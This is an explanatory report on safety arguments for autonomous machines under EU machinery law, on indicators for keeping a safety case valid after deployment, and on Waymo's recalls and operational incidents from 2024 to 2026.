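In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will become the legal basis for these duties on 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that builds machinery for its own use, so a warehouse owner who assembles a robot system in-house also takes on the manufacturer's duties.

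The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work inside an enclosed zone, to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. This is close to the separate-scanner argument. How much outside checking a maker needs depends on what performs the safety function:

| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Conventional scanner for detecting people | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body, which is an independent assessor |
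| Camera with a learned model that detects people and triggers the brakes | A notified body, if the model counts as "self-evolving" |
| Learned route planner on a robot whose scanner provides the protection | The maker |
| Learned localisation that selects the protective field | Probably a notified body, on the same condition |

The last row is an inference from the text, which covers machine-learning systems "ensuring safety functions". It gives makers another reason not to base the choice of field on the robot's position.

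Much depends on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. Most learned models on robots have weights that stay fixed after training. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers these models too, because their behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells AI assurance and would gain business from a broad reading. Some of the regulation's wording fits a narrower reading. It forbids hazardous changes to settings "during the learning phase", a rule that matters most for machines that learn on the job. But the risk that justifies an outside check is that a detector misses some people for reasons nobody can read from its code, and that risk is the same when the weights are fixed.

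Official guidance is unlikely to settle the matter soon. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had published four chapters of its guide by 11 November 2026. The editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be binding. A maker that wants to sell a robot with a learned person detector in early 2027 would be prudent to go to a notified body.

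According to the minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, and a supplementary certificate can cover just the new requirements on AI and cybersecurity. Manufacturers had asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, but in April the Commission did not foresee one.

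Those provisions also affect maps, because the maker has to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. A map used only to plan routes would fall outside this duty, while one used to set speed limits or fields would probably fall within it. As with road maps, this protection does not address outdated entries, such as the old position of a rack that somebody moved last night.

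Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", record data on safety-related decisions, and keep that data for a year. Most integrators would draw the movement space on the map, so here too a physical boundary is easier to defend than one on the map.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the main high-risk regime of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards in the meantime. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it imagines a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record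 of why.

The objection is right that nobody knows how complete the new requirements will be. Its point about timing is weaker, because the same law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then anyway. The Machinery Regulation's own logging duty would also cover the forklift in the example if a model with fixed weights counts as "self-evolving", so the lack of a definition for that term is a more urgent problem than the transfer between laws.

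### Robots on sites that nobody can prepare

No integrator can widen a pavement, mark it or put a barrier at each drop for a delivery robot, so the robot's own sensors have to handle the hazards that site preparation controls in a warehouse. The scope of the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, as ANSI lists it, excluded the additional hazards of trucks in public zones and referred to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots.

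In July 2017 a security robot made by the American company Knightscope fell down some steps into a fountain while patrolling Washington Harbour, an office and restaurant complex in Washington, D.C. Nobody was hurt. The complex was a fixed, familiar site, but it had open steps beside water, which no warehouse would leave unguarded on a robot's route. Neither a flat-beam scanner nor a line on the map can dependably keep a robot from falling down steps like these or off a loading dock.

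Stopping is also less safe outdoors. A pavement robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of cars, and one that stops on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road. Map errors therefore matter much as they do for a driverless car. If the map shows a dropped kerb in the wrong place, the robot can be stranded in traffic.

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to have a function that lets a remote supervisor monitor them, and they must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. It also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard. A robot that loses its signal halfway across a road cannot easily satisfy both requirements. Its maker could have it check the connection before it leaves the kerb, and send it only over crossings where tests have shown good coverage.

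Hospitals are partly controlled. Staff can learn to keep a corridor clear, but patients and visitors are not trained, bed frames overhang the scanner's beam, and a robot that stops safely may block an emergency team. Homes have no commissioning, and toys, pets and furniture move every day. Robot vacuum cleaners manage there because they are light and slow and have downward sensors that detect stairs without a map. At 1.5 m/s, a 30-kilogram robot has about 34 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 675 for a 600-kilogram truck. The safety case for a heavier home robot, or one with an arm that lifts pans off a stove, could not rely on the same argument.

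Accident statistics will not help the maker of a home robot much either. The European Commission hired a contractor, CSIL, to analyse accidents with high-risk machinery, partly to inform future changes to the list of machines that need outside assessment. According to the Commission's minutes, CSIL had to work mainly with workplace accidents because the European database that includes injuries elsewhere had an incompatible structure. National records were also inconsistent and short on detail, and participants at the meeting wanted to know whether the machine had been at fault in each accident. A maker that wants to claim its robot is as safe as the appliances it replaces would therefore have to collect much of the evidence itself.

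## Keeping the safety case true after deployment

The developer in district X had to pay for a new survey to discover that its cars had missed three street changes. Once a service is running, the developer needs a routine way to find out when a claim in the safety case has become false, and a procedure for responding.

### Linking each claim to an indicator

UL 4600's tool for this is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement that the developer attaches to a particular claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is false or in serious doubt. Passenger ratings are not an SPI, because a drop in them does not make any claim in the safety case false. The table gives possible SPIs for the argument about the map, with illustrative thresholds.

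| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map within tolerance at release | Kerbs, signs or signals that the map lacked from the start | One | Staff compare each correction with the original survey scans |
| 2. Changes found in time | Delay between a lasting change and the first report of it | One delay over 24 hours | Works permits, residents' complaints, quarterly surveys |
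| 3.1. Kerb detection | Distance at which a car first detected an unmapped kerb | One below 15 metres with a clear view | Driving logs |
| 3.2. Stopping distance | Braking achieved in hard stops | One below 3 metres per second squared | Wheel-speed records |
| 4. Updates do no harm | Map updates that staff withdrew, and cars running an unapproved file | One | Release history, map fingerprints |

For kerb detection, engineers can start from the moment the car passed the kerb, when its sensors had the best view, and work back through the log to the first frame that shows the kerb. This doesn't work for kerbs the car never detected, so some of the data has to come from outside the fleet, as with claim 2.

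Crashes are too rare to serve as the main indicator. A hundred cars each driving 16 hours a day cover about 584,000 hours a year. If map errors caused injury crashes at the target rate of one per 10 million hours, the fleet would have one about every 17 years. Even at ten times that rate, crashes would be nearly two years apart on average. The indicators have to count events that happen more often and usually hurt nobody.

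Some events are tolerable in small numbers, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane because it mistook a shadow for a kerb. A safety case might allow an average of two such stops a month. At that rate, about 5% of months will have five or more by chance. If the true average doubles to four, 37% of months will, so a threshold of five gives the developer about a 75% chance of noticing within three months. A threshold of four would catch the doubling in 57% of months, but would also raise a false alarm in 14% of normal months.

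### From a breach to a decision

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer could proceed like this:

1. The operator keeps cars away from similar places, before anyone knows the cause.
2. Engineers replay the event with a corrected map. If the car then drives safely, the map was at fault. If it still drives badly, correcting the map will not be enough.
3. The developer chooses a remedy.
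4. The authors of the safety case mark the claim as defeated, find every other claim that used the same evidence, and argue each one again.

| Remedy | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Map fix | An entry was wrong, and staff can find others like it |
| Software fix | The car had the right information, or could have sensed it, and acted wrongly |
| Smaller ODD | A fix will take time, but the developer can predict where or when the failure will recur |
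| Halt | Nobody can predict where it will recur, or the next event could kill someone |

Revising the safety argument can reveal a problem the engineers were not looking for. Suppose the logs contain a kerb that a car first detected at 12 metres, which defeats claim 3.1. Restating the claim at 12 metres, with no change to the software, would be enough at the district's limit of 30 km/h on a dry road, where the car stops in 9.4 metres, and at the rain limit of 25 km/h on a wet one, where it stops in about 10 metres. It would not be enough when the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, because the car is then back at 30 km/h and needs 14 metres. The lower limit therefore has to apply whenever the road is wet. This was not apparent under the old claim because 14 metres is less than the 15 metres it assumed.

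### Changes that reopen the case

The developer should also reopen parts of the case when it knows that something is about to change, without waiting for an indicator.

| Change | Claims to reopen | New evidence needed | Evidence that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map update | 1 for the edited area, and 4 | Checks on the edited entries and on everything outside them | Track tests |
| Software update | All of claim 3 | Kerb runs, replays with deleted signs, simulation | Survey records |
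| New city | All, including the context | New survey, local kerbs and signs, local law, arrangements for roadworks notices | Braking tests |
| Temporary event | 2 and 3, and the ODD | Closures, places where cars can stop, staffing of remote assistance | Survey records outside the event area |

A regulator will usually notice when a service expands to a new city. Waymo had to ask the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan when it extended its driverless service in the north and south of the state (CPUC, 2026). The request also covered a new vehicle platform, Ojai. A new vehicle matters for claim 3 because sensors in different positions may detect a low kerb at a different distance. Temporary events are much easier to overlook. A fireworks display changes neither the software nor the permanent map, and it is not on California's list of changes that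 need a new application.

### Seven Waymo recalls

Waymo's recall reports are the best public record of such assumptions failing. Waymo owns the cars and updates them remotely, so a recall involves a report to NHTSA and usually new software, with no visit to a garage. The reports describe defects, not safety arguments, so the failed assumptions in this table are inferences.

| Recall and date of report | Vehicles | Assumption that failed | Remedy | Would a better map have helped? |
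|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-049, June 2024 | 672 | The map has a hard edge beside every permanent pole in the road | New software and new map | Yes |
| 25E-034, May 2025 | 1,212 | The car detects chains and gates and stops for them | New software | Partly |
| 25E-084, December 2025 | 3,067 | A new release still waits for school buses | Urgent software update | No |
| 26E-026, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car that detects deep water stops | Tighter weather limits and map changes, with a final remedy to follow | Partly |
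| 26E-035, June 2026 | 3,871 | The car recognises a closed freeway and stays out | New software, better data on planned closures, more remote assistance | Yes, for planned closures |
| 26E-086, November 2026 | 4,488 | The remedy for 26E-035 works | No freeway driving; final remedy in development | Partly |
| 26E-087, November 2026 | 4,488 | The car obeys an officer it can no longer see | New software | No |

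The pole recall is the only one that lists the map itself as a defective component. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision happened only when the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car steer away, all at the same time.

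Waymo's specification required the missing edge, so the map was wrong at release rather than outdated. A rule check could have found the error if the map recorded the pole. Waymo updated both the software and the map, and every car had both updates within 16 days of the crash. The software change was worth making even with a corrected map, because surveyors will miss other poles.

The problem with chains and gates took much longer to fix. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with such barriers since December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more, none of which injured anyone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo replied that its processes had already identified the problem and that improvements were under way. The corrected software took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, and the last listed collision happened during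 that rollout. A map can record a gate's location so that cars approach it slowly, but a car can tell whether the gate is shut only by live sensing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood case of 20 April 2026, in which an unoccupied car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The tighter weather limits and map changes took effect the same day. Combining a forecast with a map of roads that tend to flood is a sensible use of fixed knowledge. The limits were probably too loose at first, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May when its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA told the company to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

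#### The freeway closures

The freeway recalls are the clearest case of a remedy that did not prevent further incidents. Six of the incidents behind the June recall happened in Phoenix in April 2026, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It had not finished deploying a remedy when it first reported the recall to NHTSA on 17 June. An amended report, which NHTSA received on 2 July, describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

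On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other cities.

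Waymo's November report lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The total is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 cars in the 38 days up to 18 May. Without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June remedy reduced the rate. An indicator for this claim needs mileage or, better, the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

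In the spring, Waymo stopped or limited freeway driving within days of each cluster of events. But in the autumn, its cars were still entering closed lanes on 9 November, more than five weeks after the start of the period the report covers. If the threshold for stopping freeway service had been one car in a closed lane, Waymo would have stopped service in early October.

An up-to-date feed of closures would have kept cars out of planned construction zones, but it could not have included a moving line of patrol cars. Waymo replied that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so in practice the company must argue those claims again.

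### Conditions that no stored map contains

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's map still showed the signals in the right places. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm their choices, and so many requests arrived at once that replies came late and cars waited in the road. According to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation, cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

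The failed assumption was that cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours and each request takes three minutes. On average, five members of staff would be busy. If a power cut made every car ask three times an hour, 150 would be busy. A safety case that counts remote assistance as part of the fallback has to cover the hour of highest demand. Waymo had set its confirmation rule when its fleet was much smaller. The company paused the service that day and told the cars to pull over and park. It said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they hesitate less.

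The gridlock of 4 July 2026 happened during a planned event. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and the city had arranged a geofence, a boundary meant to manage the traffic. Dozens of Waymos were still stranded, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis waiting behind one disabled car instead of driving round it. Each car was probably following a reasonable rule about queues, but because they all had the same rule, the queue could not clear itself.

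Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said that its roadside team had worked quickly with the authorities. Uber, a competitor in the city, attributed several key obstructions to Waymo in a letter, but Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that the large number of private cars also contributed. Tow trucks could not get through, and some removals took three to four hours. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies adapt their routes in real time, share live data with cities, keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, and show by testing that their vehicles can handle large events. The testing requirement would make a temporary event a formal trigger for revising the safety case.

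Emergency scenes are the most common condition of this kind. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Its administrator called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Functional insufficiency is a term from ISO 21448, and the letter in effect moves emergency scenes from the unknown unsafe situations to the known ones, so a developer can no longer leave them to residual risk. NHTSA promised to meet with developers by the end of the month but set no deadline for a fix.

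California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This would have helped only so much in the power cut, because answering a call quickly doesn't guarantee that the car gets moved. The city's dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, or nearly six minutes a call.

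The hand-signal recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The remedy is for the car to remember the signal while the officer is hidden, just as it should keep obeying a mapped stop sign hidden by a lorry. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

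### How fast to update

Frequent updates are the main defence against an outdated map, but each software release is a partly new system that has driven few miles. The school bus recall is the best evidence for caution. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were impeding a bus or other priority vehicle. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software began to classify cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The cars then drove off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The fault came from the interaction between the old feature and the new prediction software, so tests of the prediction software alone might well have passed.

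Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events. On 30 October the company decided to release an urgent fix outside its normal schedule, and the fix reached every car by 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The monitoring worked, but 56 days passed between the first event and the update of the last car.

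The fix may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

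Releasing the new software to a few cars first would probably not have revealed this defect through police citations. Police issued 12 citations for it in 51 days, when the fleet had about 3,000 cars, or roughly one per 13,000 car-days. A one-week trial on 1% of the fleet gives about 210 car-days, so the chance of a citation would have been under 2%. A two-week trial on 10% of the fleet would have had a chance of about 28%. Counting every bus that a car passed wrongly, whether or not an officer noticed, would find the defect sooner.

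Mileage cannot establish the safety of each release either. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. By the 3/n rule, a month without a crash that caused serious injury or death would show that the rate of such crashes is below about 0.18 per million miles, barely under the human rate of 0.21. If a release lasted only a week, the same clean record would show only that the rate is below about 0.77. A developer that updates often therefore depends on the argument that a new release made nothing worse, and that argument was false for the August release.

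But slow updates can also hurt people. If Waymo had needed months of validation before it could close flood-prone roads, its cars would have kept driving on them through the spring storms. The dispute is easier to handle if developers distinguish between kinds of updates, as the rule on urgent map updates in district X already does. Software that changes how the car predicts or yields should go through the full set of tests before release, including scenarios that the engineers believe the change does not affect.

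Restrictions also carry some risk, because a car barred from freeways makes the same journey on streets with more pedestrians. Urgent software fixes are harder to classify, because the existing version is known to be dangerous and the replacement has had little testing. Developers could at least keep these fixes small. Waymo's urgent school bus release also contained other enhancements to behaviour around school buses, and each extra change makes it harder to work out which one was responsible if the violations continue.
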